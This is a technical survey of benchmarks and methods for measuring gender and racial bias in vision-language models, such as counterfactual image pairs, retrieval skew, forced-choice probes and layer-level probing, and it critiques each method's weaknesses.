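Most retrieval and captioning tests compare averages for men and women. *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests neglect individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people alike. The invented example below shows the difference, using a model that estimates the probability that the person in a picture is a doctor.

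| Scene | Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Operating theatre | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Gender changes the answer in both scenes, but the group averages are equal because the changes cancel out. Matched pairs alone do not solve this, since the signed differences also average to zero. The absolute differences average 0.20, but random variation inflates that score, as it does MaxSkew.

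### How researchers make the pairs

Nobody can photograph the same moment twice with a person of a different gender, so researchers use image generators.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, edited 11,541 real photographs from COCO that each showed one person. They cut out the box around the person, edited it using the image-editing model InstructPix2Pix with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back into the untouched background. They made both male and female edits of each photograph, so both images in each final pair are edited.

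Many edits were poor, so Smith and colleagues filtered them. They used CLIP embeddings to find the real and edited pictures of people most similar to each edit, and kept the edit only if enough of these neighbours were real photographs and enough had the intended gender. This left 3,973 photographs with one male and one female version each. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 83.9% of edits before filtering and 95.5% afterwards, compared with 93.6% for the original photographs. This check is partly circular because the filter also used CLIP.

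In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated each set of images from one caption template. A set might show a construction worker as a man and a woman of each of six races, 12 images in all. Changing one word of a prompt can alter the whole picture, so the researchers used cross-attention control, which keeps the layout similar by reusing one image's map of which words influence which parts of the picture for the next. They generated 100 versions of every set and discarded most of them.

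| Stage | Sets remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated | 312,000 |
| After CLIP checked that images matched their captions and resembled each other | 21,359 |
| After removal of sexual and other unsafe content | 21,116 |
| After CLIP checked that the gender, race or physical trait was recognisable | 13,824 |

The final collection has 170,832 images and covers 158 of the original 260 occupations. People judged that 90.8% of 1,200 images sampled before the last filter showed the right occupation, gender and race. The last filter raised this to 97.5%. These figures measure how well each picture fits its caption, not how much clothing, pose or background changed within a set.

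Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a much smaller collection, PAIRS, by hand. They started with a person in a scene, using the image generator Midjourney, and requested variations until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They inspected every picture and accepted small differences that a human viewer would find irrelevant. PAIRS has 50 scenes and 200 images.

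### Searching matched images

Smith and colleagues first showed how much COCO affects retrieval scores. They built a search program that removed all gendered words from captions, then compared the captions by counting shared words. It had no way to prefer a gender, yet its Bias@10 on COCO was 0.24, against 0.23 for CLIP. On a version of COCO with equal numbers of men and women, its MaxSkew@25 was still 0.25, against 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for a random ranking. Balancing the totals does not help when most of the images that match a search, such as one for skateboarding, show men.

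They then compared five encoders on the original photographs, a balanced selection of them, and the edited pairs. CLIP-clip and DebiasCLIP are versions of CLIP altered to reduce gender bias. The table gives MaxSkew@25.

| Model | Original photographs | Balanced photographs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
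| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models fell from 0.06 to 0.02. Smith and colleagues conclude that measured gender bias comes largely from backgrounds and scenes associated with gender rather than from gender itself.

Backgrounds seem to explain much of the difference between models, but only a small part of each model's score. If the edits had no effect on an encoder's output, the male and female versions of a photograph would be equally similar to the query and appear next to each other. The top 25 would then contain 12 complete pairs and one extra image, giving a MaxSkew of ln(0.52 / 0.5) = 0.04. If the edits added only random noise, the score could rise to about 0.14. CLIP's 0.23 is well above both values and corresponds to about 16 images of one gender and 9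 of the other. The fixed background cannot explain this excess, which must come from the edited person.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues searched their generated images with neutral queries such as "a construction worker" and counted how many of the top 12 results showed each of the 12 combinations of race and gender. For the occupations held back for testing, MaxSkew@12 averaged 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP.

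These values look high because the test has 12 groups and only 12 results. If m of the 12 images belong to the most common group, MaxSkew is ln(m). When the groups are equally large and the ranking is random, m is 2 with probability 0.31, 3 with probability 0.52 and 4 with probability 0.14. A random ranking would therefore score about 1.02 on average, the same as CLIP, so CLIP's average alone is not evidence that it favours particular groups. ALIP's average is clearly higher than chance would produce.

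The results for single occupations show how gender and race can interact. For "doctor", CLIP returned slightly more women than men but no Black women. OpenCLIP favoured Asian men, and three other encoders favoured Indian men. However, each search returned 12 results, so a missing group is not unusual.

### Choosing between two jobs

Generative models can be questioned more directly. Fraser and Kiritchenko showed four of them (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) 20 scenes in which a person's job was unclear. For example, they asked whether a person in hospital scrubs was a doctor or a nurse. An unbiased model could decline to choose, or it could use some other clue and give the same answer for all four versions of the scene.

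The researchers scored an answer as 1 if it named the job with more men, −1 if it named the job with more women and 0 otherwise. All four models averaged significantly higher scores for images of men. They tended to call a man with a headset a system administrator and a woman with one a receptionist. Each average uses 120 answers, but these come from only 20 scenes, so the results for individual jobs are weak evidence.

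GenderBias-VL uses similar questions on a much larger scale. Xiao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate pictures of workers and InstructPix2Pix to change their gender. They kept a pair only if each image showed one person and CLIP recognised the intended gender. They chose the answer options using US labour statistics and CLIP similarity scores. Each question offers the correct job and a similar one dominated by the other gender, such as aircraft pilot and flight attendant.

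The benchmark combines 5,924 image pairs and 486 occupation pairs into 34,581 question pairs. The same image can appear with up to ten alternative occupations, so the questions are not independent.

For each occupation, the score starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct job:

bias(job) = average of [P(job | man) − P(job | woman)].

For a job m dominated by men and a job f dominated by women, the pair's score is

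B = ½ [bias(m) − bias(f)].

Suppose a model identifies pilots with probability 0.80 when they are men and 0.60 when they are women, a bias of 0.20. For flight attendants, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.80, a bias of −0.10. B is then ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A positive score means the model follows the stereotype. The study emphasizes individual fairness, but the formula averages signed differences within each occupation, so opposite effects in individual images can cancel out.

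The test has three versions, which change the gender in both the image and the question, only in the image, or only in the question with the person greyed out. Averaged over 15 open models and all three versions, the size of B was 3.09 points. Some pairs had far larger scores. With gender changed in both image and question, InternLM-XComposer2 reached 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist.

The table shows selected results for the version that changes only the image. The third column gives the change in accuracy when the two answers swap places.

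| Model | Accuracy (%) | Effect of answer order (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2 | 95.6 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 55.4 | 86.4 | 0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 68.8 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.6 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78.1 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| RLHF-V | 71.3 | 19.0 | 10.5 |

Xiao and colleagues observe that more accurate models are more biased and suggest that this is probably inevitable, because better models fit a biased world more closely. Sensitivity to answer order is another possible explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B almost always chose the answer in the same position, whatever the picture showed, and a model's answers cannot vary with the person's gender if they don't depend on the picture. Answer order changed accuracy by less than 25 points for five of the 15 models, which had an average bias of 6.2 points.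 The other ten, whose accuracy changed by more than 50 points, had an average bias of 1.7 points. Among the five that used the pictures, higher accuracy did not go with more bias. The overall average of 3.09 points therefore understates the bias of models that could do the task.

Across occupations, the direction of bias broadly followed the gender makeup of the US workforce, with an average correlation of 0.68. Financial managers were one exception. Most are women in the workforce statistics, but InstructBLIP treated the job as more masculine than eight of the ten jobs paired with it.

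Xiao and colleagues also found that bias from changing the image correlated strongly with bias from changing the question (0.77). Bias in generative models correlated less with bias in their CLIP encoders (0.26). They infer that the language model is the main source of bias. Answer order weakens this argument too, since LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose correlation with its encoder was 0.00, hardly used the image. For InternLM-XComposer2, the correlation was 0.52.

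GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro were also biased, and Gemini-Pro's bias was nearly three times GPT-4o's. This comparison used only the ten job pairs on which open models were most biased, so it is weak evidence of how biased the two models are on the average question. In the journal version, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the number of open models to 19.

### Free descriptions of matched people

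Asking a model to choose between two jobs can miss bias that appears in longer answers. In PAIRS, direct questions about crime produced no significant difference between Black and white people. When the four models wrote stories and descriptions, all four associated a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit with crime, but none did so for a white woman in the same scene.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) examines the free text that models write about the 171,000 generated images from SocialCounterfactuals. Five open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters produced more than 57 million responses. One prompt was a request for five keywords about the person's characteristics. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample.

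Their main score, MaxToxicity, uses Perspective, an automatic service that rates offensive language from 0 to 1. For each set of matched images, it is

MaxToxicity = highest toxicity in the set − lowest toxicity in the set.

With the keyword prompt, the open models had average differences between 0.10 and 0.20 on sets that varied race and gender. In the tenth of sets with the largest differences, the difference was at least 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the model.

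MaxToxicity has the same weakness as MaxSkew. The models choose their words partly at random, so even 12 responses to the same image would differ in toxicity. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the size of the set, and with normally distributed noise it is about a quarter larger for 30 responses than for 12. This may partly explain why MaxToxicity was often highest for the sets that varied race and physical traits, which contain 30 images, while the others contain 10 or 12.

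The score also does not identify which group received the most toxic response. Howard, Fraser and colleagues therefore counted how often each group did so in the cases with the largest differences. Black men and women accounted for 40 to 50% of these cases, although they appear in 2 of 12 images. In the sets that combined physical traits with gender, obese people accounted for 60 to 80%, although they appear in 2 of 10 images.

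Gender alone had less effect. When the models rated people's job performance from 1 to 10, they gave similar scores to men and women of the same body type, and lower scores to obese people of both genders. Gender had more effect on word choice. Descriptions of Black men used "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" unusually often, and those of Black women used "sassy", "bossy" and "curvy". A model can therefore give men and women similar ratings and still describe them with different stereotypes.

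### Who is performing the activity?

All these tests show or score only one person at a time. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) uses scenes in which a man and a woman both appear but only one performs an activity. Its images, about 5,500 generated with DALL-E 3, show activities that language models or web captions associate with one gender. Twelve encoders chose between two captions, such as "a woman is repairing and a man is in the scene" and the same sentence with the genders reversed.

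| People in the image | Person performing the activity | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | Expected or unexpected gender | 80% |
| Two | Expected gender | Just over 60% |
| Two | Unexpected gender | Below 50% |

When a picture showed both a man and a woman, accuracy was on average 13.2 points lower if the person of the unexpected gender performed the activity. Abdollahi and colleagues also report a drop of 33.2 points when a person of the expected gender is added to a picture of someone of the unexpected gender performing the activity. Most of this larger drop comes from adding a second person, which lowers accuracy by nearly 20 points even when the scene fits the stereotype. With one person in the picture, recognising that person's gender is enough to choose the right caption, but with two the model must also identify who is performing the activity.

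In the reverse test, the encoders received a caption and chose between two images. They were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Together, the results suggest that the encoders barely recognised who was acting and tended to favour the caption that fit the stereotype. Tests of the text encoders support this reading. In 11 of the 12 models, neutral sentences such as "a person is repairing" lay closer to the version with the expected gender for at least 60% of the activities drawn from web captions.

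In GABInsight, the two captions for each image are matched, but the images are not counterfactual pairs because the researchers deliberately varied settings, clothing and ages. The 13.2-point gap is therefore between results on different pictures, and could partly arise because DALL-E 3 draws some activities less clearly for the unexpected gender. An automatic measure of realism gave similar scores for both groups (12.1 and 11.7), but it does not test whether the activity is equally easy to recognise.

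### Real photographs without matched pairs

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) used real photographs and did not try to match individuals. It tested 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on 5,000 images from FairFace, MIAP, PHASE and PATA, balanced by gender. The questions covered 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations. None named a gender, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

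YGap is the difference in how readily a model answers "yes" for men and for women:

YGap = average P(yes) for images of men − average P(yes) for images of women.

If the average probability of "yes" to a question about arrogance is 0.35 for men and 0.25 for women, YGap is 0.10. Nobody can judge the qualities in these questions from a photograph, so ideally the models would choose "unsure". They did so for 9 to 31% of prompts, depending on the model family.

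Every model had a statistically significant gender gap for more than 65% of the traits, and Bunny-8B and BakLLaVA had one for 95%. The models associated "moody", "arrogant" and "stubborn" more with men, but also "humble". They attributed most of the skills more often to women, and some models reproduced real gender imbalances in occupations. The percentages show how many traits have a gap, not how large the gaps are. With thousands of images, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

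YGap compares a group of men with a group of women, using different photographs for each. If more of the men wear suits, a model that associates suits with competence will have a gap even if it ignores gender. To reduce this risk, the researchers had another model flag pictures that revealed a job, and removed them. The remaining photographs of men and women can still differ in facial expressions, hairstyles and other clothing. If the women smile more, for instance, the smiles alone could produce a gap for "moody".

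### Does only gender change?

Image generators have learned associations between gender and appearance, which can undermine counterfactual pairs meant to avoid this problem. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to make someone more feminine may add pink clothes, and one to make someone more masculine may add a beard. In the pictures that Howard, Madasu and colleagues inspected, Stable Diffusion failed to produce male midwives or maids. It also drew "football player" as an American football player for some racial groups and a soccer player for others.

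*Strike a POSE* (2026) gives an image generator the same starting noise and the same prompt except for the word "man" or "woman", then measures differences in pose, gaze, activity and attire. The gender word causes every difference within such a pair, but the images may differ in more than gender. If "woman" also changes what an engineer is doing, a vision-language model that sees the two pictures may respond to the activity.

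GenderBias-VL is designed so that, ideally, half of its comparisons start with a man whom the editor turns into a woman, and half with the reverse. If editing makes an occupation harder to recognise, the effect then cancels out in the average. Changes that always accompany one gender, such as different clothes, do not cancel out. The filters do not remove them either, because they check the number of people and the gender but not whether the uniform stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues accept that bias in the generator may affect their results.

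Fraser and Kiritchenko reply that it is also a problem if small changes in a picture increase a model's bias. This is a fair point about reliability, but it does not show that gender caused the difference. A stronger check would compare two versions of the same scene that both show men. If the model's answers vary as much between these as between a man and a woman, the test has measured the model's sensitivity to small changes.

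Howard, Fraser and colleagues checked for similar patterns in 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA again produced the most toxic text, and all five open models produced the most for pictures of Black people. Toxic responses therefore do not occur only with artificial images. But the photographs are not matched, and the results agree with those from artificial images more on race than on gender. *Balancing the Picture* and SocialCounterfactuals also used their images to retrain or test encoders. One retrained model was later tested on real photographs, but that test is evidence about mitigation more than about whether results from artificial images hold for real ones.

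A more basic objection is that nobody can change a person's gender and hold the rest of their life constant, because gender shapes experience and opportunity. Howard, Fraser and colleagues cite Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who made this argument about race in 2018. They accept it for people but reply that their test changes an image, which has no life history. It is still unclear which visible features count as part of gender. Long hair or a dress may be part of what makes viewers perceive a woman, or it may be a spurious feature that the test should hold constant. A developer who wants to know how a product treats typical pictures of women might let such features vary with gender, while a researcher trying to isolate the effect of gender would hold them constant.

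*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) takes the stricter approach of editing only the face in a real photograph, leaving the clothes, body and setting unchanged. It then asks models to compare people, classify them or recommend a salary. This removes many alternative explanations, but changing the face may not be enough to change the perceived gender. When Smith and colleagues tried a crude version, pasting random FairFace faces into COCO photographs, CLIP recognised the intended gender in only 67.9% of them. Their edits of the whole person reached 95.5% after filtering, but those edits could also change clothes and hair.

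## Tests with ambiguous images and inside the model

Developers can train a model to avoid specifying a person's gender when the image doesn't make it clear. An early example is Equalizer, the captioning model in *Women also Snowboard* (2018), which wrote "person" when a photograph showed only someone's hands and arms. Newer generative models often do the same. But a model that writes a neutral caption may still associate the picture with one gender. Researchers test for this by requiring the model to choose a gender, or by examining the numbers it computes before it answers.

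### Pictures that hide gender

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used the image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash to make more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured people at work. One person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The set covers 15 occupations, with 60 images each in the main test. The researchers showed the pictures to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

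The first prompt was "Describe what this person is doing". Both Qwen models and InternVL almost never named a gender, so their reveal rate was close to zero. LLaVA named a gender more often and usually chose "male", including for 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the neutral descriptions to alignment, the further training that steers models towards acceptable answers. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since the models could reuse "this person" and had to describe only an activity.

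The second was a forced-choice prompt, which required a one-word reply to the question "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often each model answered "male" for 11 of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | LLaVA (%) | InternVL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
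| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Women make up an average of 58% of workers across the 15 occupations, but the models answered "female" for only 12 to 24% of the images. Makeup artist was the only job for which all four models mostly answered "female". No model mostly answered "female" for a job done mainly by men.

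All four models called pilots female more often than they called hairdressers female, the reverse of the workforce figures. A general lean towards "male" does not fully explain these answers. Details of the pictures, such as clothing or posture, probably affected them too.

### What a forced guess can show

Forcing a model to guess does not reflect ordinary use, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues present it as a controlled probe. Other tests let models express uncertainty. *HumaniBench* (2025), for example, instructs them to answer "Uncertain" when the visible evidence is ambiguous.

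The percentages also don't measure how strongly a model favors one gender. Suppose it gives "male" a probability of 51% and "female" 49% for every picture of a chef. If it always returns the more probable word, it will answer "male" 100% of the time. The probabilities would distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

The order of the options may also have affected the answers. The question always mentions "male" first, and answer order largely determined an older LLaVA model's choices in the GenderBias-VL tests. Order cannot explain everything here, since the answers vary by occupation, but a constant tendency to choose the first option would produce the same one-sided pattern. Reversing the options would test this. The researchers also ran the question without an image to find each model's default answer, but the paper does not report the results.

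The pictures may be less ambiguous than intended. The setting stays visible when a person is hidden, and it can carry gender cues, as *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) found for photographs. The image generator may also have drawn faceless figures with builds or clothes that most viewers would read as male. The paper includes no human guesses about these pictures, so it is unclear how far the models' answers differ from people's.

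### Reading associations from image tokens

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined how the models represent these pictures internally. A generative model divides an image into patches and turns each into a visual token, a list of numbers. The visual tokens then pass through the layers of the language model along with the words of the prompt, and each layer updates them. The researchers' measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), estimates whether a token lies closer to words for women or words for men at a given layer:

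1. They embed equal numbers of female terms ("woman", "mother", "she") and male terms ("man", "father", "he") using the model's own text representations.
2. They take each visual token at the chosen layer and place it in the same space as the words. For this they use LatentLens, a method for finding text whose internal representation resembles that of an image patch.
3. They find the token's 20 nearest gendered words by cosine similarity, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and average the values.
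4. They average the 5% of tokens with the largest scores in either direction to get a score for the image.

For one token with k neighbours, the score is

LALS = (number of female words − number of male words) / k.

A token with 14 female and 6 male words among its 20 neighbours scores (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.40. The scale runs from −1 (all male words) to +1 (all female words).

Several checks suggest that the score responds to gender. In a kitchen scene, adding a man produced male-leaning scores on the patches that showed him, and adding a woman produced female-leaning ones. Scores averaged 0.001 across ten scenes without people. When the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "male" and "female" among the words, the signal fell by 98%.

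They also report that using 10, 20 or 50 neighbours changed the results by less than 15%. But the main word list has only 42 terms. If each term had one entry, the 50 nearest neighbours would include the whole list and the score would always be zero. The reference set must therefore hold more than one entry per term or include other words.

As a further check, the researchers used 200 images of people whose gender was visible to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the model's internal numbers. The probe was right 97% of the time at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous images, its estimated probability of "female" had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS, so each measure accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other.

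The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that this correlation was computed from about 30 images. With a sample that small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.74. The two methods agree to some extent, but not closely enough to treat LALS as a precise measure for a single image. Some disagreement is expected, since the probe was trained on images of visible people and LALS also responds to clothing and surroundings.

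Colour alone can shift the LALS score. In Qwen2-VL, changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male association, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female association compared with blue ones. LALS may therefore reflect how close pink is to words for women, even if the model does not represent the worker as a woman.

### Where the female association fades

Marin-Llobet and colleagues computed LALS at successive layers and grouped the occupations by the direction of the score in the middle of the network and by the models' majority answer to the forced-choice prompt.

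| Group | Examples | Middle layers | Final layers | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male agreement | Firefighter, construction worker | Male | Male, often more strongly | "Male" |
| Female agreement | Nurse, makeup artist | Strongly female | Female, but weaker | "Female" |
| Divergence | Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | Moderately female | Close to zero, sometimes male | "Male" |

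No occupation that leaned male internally produced mostly "female" answers. The researchers conclude that the late layers act as an asymmetric filter that lets male associations through and suppresses female ones. All four models showed a version of this pattern, and it was mildest in LLaVA.

The same curves would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the late layers move every image towards male words by a similar amount. This would make male-leaning jobs more male and female-leaning jobs less female without any mechanism specific to women. The near-zero scores for scenes without people count against such a shift, but the paper does not give them layer by layer.

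The method of finding nearest words could itself produce this kind of shift. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that their method made 68% of visual tokens interpretable on average, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods. The figure was 55 to 62% for Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In a November 2026 update, they traced drops in three models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, to "hub neighbours", a few text entries that become the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image shows.

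If some of the gendered words in LALS act as hubs, they could push every picture in the same direction. Shuffling the labels would not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between a hub and its gender. Krojer and colleagues removed the hubs by rescaling each dimension of the representations. Repeating LALS with that correction would test for the problem directly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how much their layer curves depend on LatentLens.

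The paper's comparison with real photographs is too small to show whether they give the same results as generated images. It used Qwen2-VL and 10 images per condition, and compared the shape of the layer curves for the two kinds of image. The correlation was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, although the nurse photographs also included doctors. The p-values imply that each correlation is based on only seven layers. More importantly, neither job belongs to the divergence group, so the paper's central finding still rests on generated images.

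Alignment does not seem to have created the pattern. An earlier version of Qwen2-VL, not yet trained to follow instructions, showed a milder decline in the female association. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) reached a related conclusion about text-only models, that alignment reduces the bias in their answers but leaves gender encoded inside them.

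In Qwen2-VL's late layers, the written words "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" became more female-associated, while pictures became less so. Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer that the bias originates in the image encoder. But the decline for pictures occurs in the language model's layers, so the comparison shows that the association changes differently there for words and image patches, not that the encoder is the source.

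In *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) also found a late change, using a different method. They asked models which gender does a given job better "in our society", with options that included "Male", "Female" and "Equal". Models such as LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B favoured fair answers most in their intermediate layers, and fairness fluctuated in the last ten. This supports looking beyond the final answer, but the question was about men and women in general, so the result is not evidence that models suppress a female reading of a particular picture.

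### Does the internal association affect the answer?

LALS measures an association but cannot, on its own, show that the model uses it. Krojer and colleagues likewise did not study whether LatentLens readings affect a model's behaviour. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore altered the visual tokens and checked whether the model's answers changed.

They first subtracted the average embedding of the male terms from that of the female terms and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a gender direction d. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed this direction from every visual token h:

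new h = h − (h · d) d.

The product h · d measures how far the token points along d, so subtracting that amount leaves no component in that direction. They tested 20 images for each of seven occupations. The table shows the four occupations for which they report a fall in "female" answers.

| Occupation | "Female" answers before | "Female" answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
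| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |

Firefighters remained at 0%. The result suggests that the mid-network association contributes to the model's "female" answers. With 20 images, however, the change for librarians is only two answers, and the paper reports no comparison with removing a random direction. Removing gender information moved the answers towards "male", which would make sense if "male" is the model's default when an image gives little evidence of gender.

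The opposite test had a stronger effect. The researchers added a female direction, this time derived from images of visible men and women, to the visual tokens of three occupations in the divergence group. When they did this at the middle layers, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Information in the visual tokens can therefore change the answer, but such a large artificial change does not show how the model normally reaches it.

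Adding the female direction at the late layers did not change the answers, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea of a late filter. By that stage, the information used to answer may already have moved from the visual tokens to the text tokens. If so, the later fading of a female association from the visual tokens cannot cause the model to answer "male". The test is not conclusive, because the same addition is proportionally smaller in late layers, where the token values are larger. The researchers say they have not located the source of the suppression.

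The internal association could still matter in products that reuse a model's embeddings without generating text. In a preliminary search test, 70 to 80% of the nearest matches for ambiguous images of florists and preschool teachers were images of women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the reference images showed women in indoor service settings and men doing physical work outdoors, so the search may have matched the scenes rather than gender.

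### Measuring the effect of one component

Causal mediation analysis is another way to look inside a model. It splits the effect of an input change into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen component, and a direct effect, which takes every other route. Researchers estimate the indirect effect by altering that component while holding the input fixed.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied this to GLIP, a model that detects objects in images, in *Images Speak Louder than Words*. For each object, they measured how often GLIP reported it when it was absent, then added up the absolute differences in this rate between images of men and images of women. On COCO the total was 1.434. When they compared random splits of images of one gender, the total was 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, so chance explains only part of the 1.434.

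Hiding the people in the images reduced the score by 33%, while replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person" reduced it by 15%. On a second dataset the reductions were 13% and 6%. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute about twice as much to the bias as text. The two changes are not equivalent, though, because hiding a person also removes their pose, clothes and anything they are holding. The text was only a list of object names, so it gave the model little linguistic information.

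Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, examined individual layers in eight generative models. They kept the image fixed and changed the gender word in a question. For example, they would show a model a photograph of a female doctor and ask both "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" and "Is there a male doctor in the photo?" The total effect is the resulting change in the model's tendency to say "yes".

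The researchers then ran the question with the wrong gender again, but replaced the activations (the numbers a layer produces) at one layer with a mixture. By default, 40% of the mixture came from the run with the correct gender. If this moves the answer back towards "yes", that layer has an indirect effect. For example, if the probability of "yes" is 0.70 for the correct gender and 0.50 for the wrong one, the total effect is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20. If the replacement raises the second figure to 0.62, the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12, which is 60% of the total effect.

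The table gives these shares for four of the models on images from FACET.

| Model | First language layer | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Image-encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | 0% |

A share above 100% means the remaining direct effect has the opposite sign. Replacement had the greatest influence in the deeper language layers, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers are the most sensitive. This is compatible with the finding about GLIP, since changing a word in the question first affects the part of the model that processes the question.

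The reported shares of 34 to 79% for LLaVA's image encoder are hard to explain. That encoder processes the picture separately from the question, so its activations should be identical for both versions of the question. Replacing them with a mixture of identical values should have no effect, as in the InstructBLIP results. The reported shares may therefore come from the replacement procedure itself.

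The total effect also does not measure bias. If the photograph shows a female doctor, an accurate model should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a large change indicates correct recognition. To measure bias, the test would have to compare errors for men and women, or for stereotypical and unexpected occupations. Zhao and colleagues also caution that forced replacement measures sensitivity to an engineered change. Their estimates of the indirect effect in normal operation were close to zero.

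They then tested whether a layer's measured effect predicts the result of changing that layer. In six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they reduced some of the weights and recorded the change in their bias score. The reported correlation between the measured effect and this change was only 0.33. Language layer 16 had the second-largest measured effect of the six, but weakening it to 70% of its original strength changed the score by 0.003. The same intervention at the first image layer, which had a much smaller measured effect, changed the score by 0.183.

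With six layers, a correlation of 0.33 is indistinguishable from zero. Calculated from the size of each effect, the correlation in the paper's figures is about −0.18, so layers with larger effects had slightly smaller changes in the score. It is also doubtful that the intervention reduced bias. The score is the average probability of "yes" to the question with the wrong gender, so a higher score means more wrong answers, but the paper labels an increase as an improvement. Weakening layer 31 raised the score from 0.326 to about 0.51.

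The general warning is better supported by research on text models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, which locates the layers involved in recalling a fact, does not indicate which layer to edit to change that fact. An edit at one layer can override information held in another. A developer who wants to reduce gender bias by altering a single layer would therefore need to test the altered model's answers directly and check that it can still recognise what is in the picture.

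## Checks on the benchmarks: do the scores reflect gender?

A difference in how a model treats photographs of men and of women is evidence of gender bias only if the model is responding to gender. It may instead be responding to a spurious feature, such as an object or background that is correlated with gender in the set of images.

### Clues to gender outside the person

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the labelled gender from altered versions of COCO and Open Images photographs. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random image of a woman as more likely to be female than a random image of a man. Random guessing scores 50%.

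| What the classifier could see | AUC on COCO (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| Everything except the person, cut out along the outline | 79.6 |
| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4 |
| The person's outline only | 74.8 |
| Everything outside a box around the person | 70.8 |
| The size and position of that box | 58.0 |
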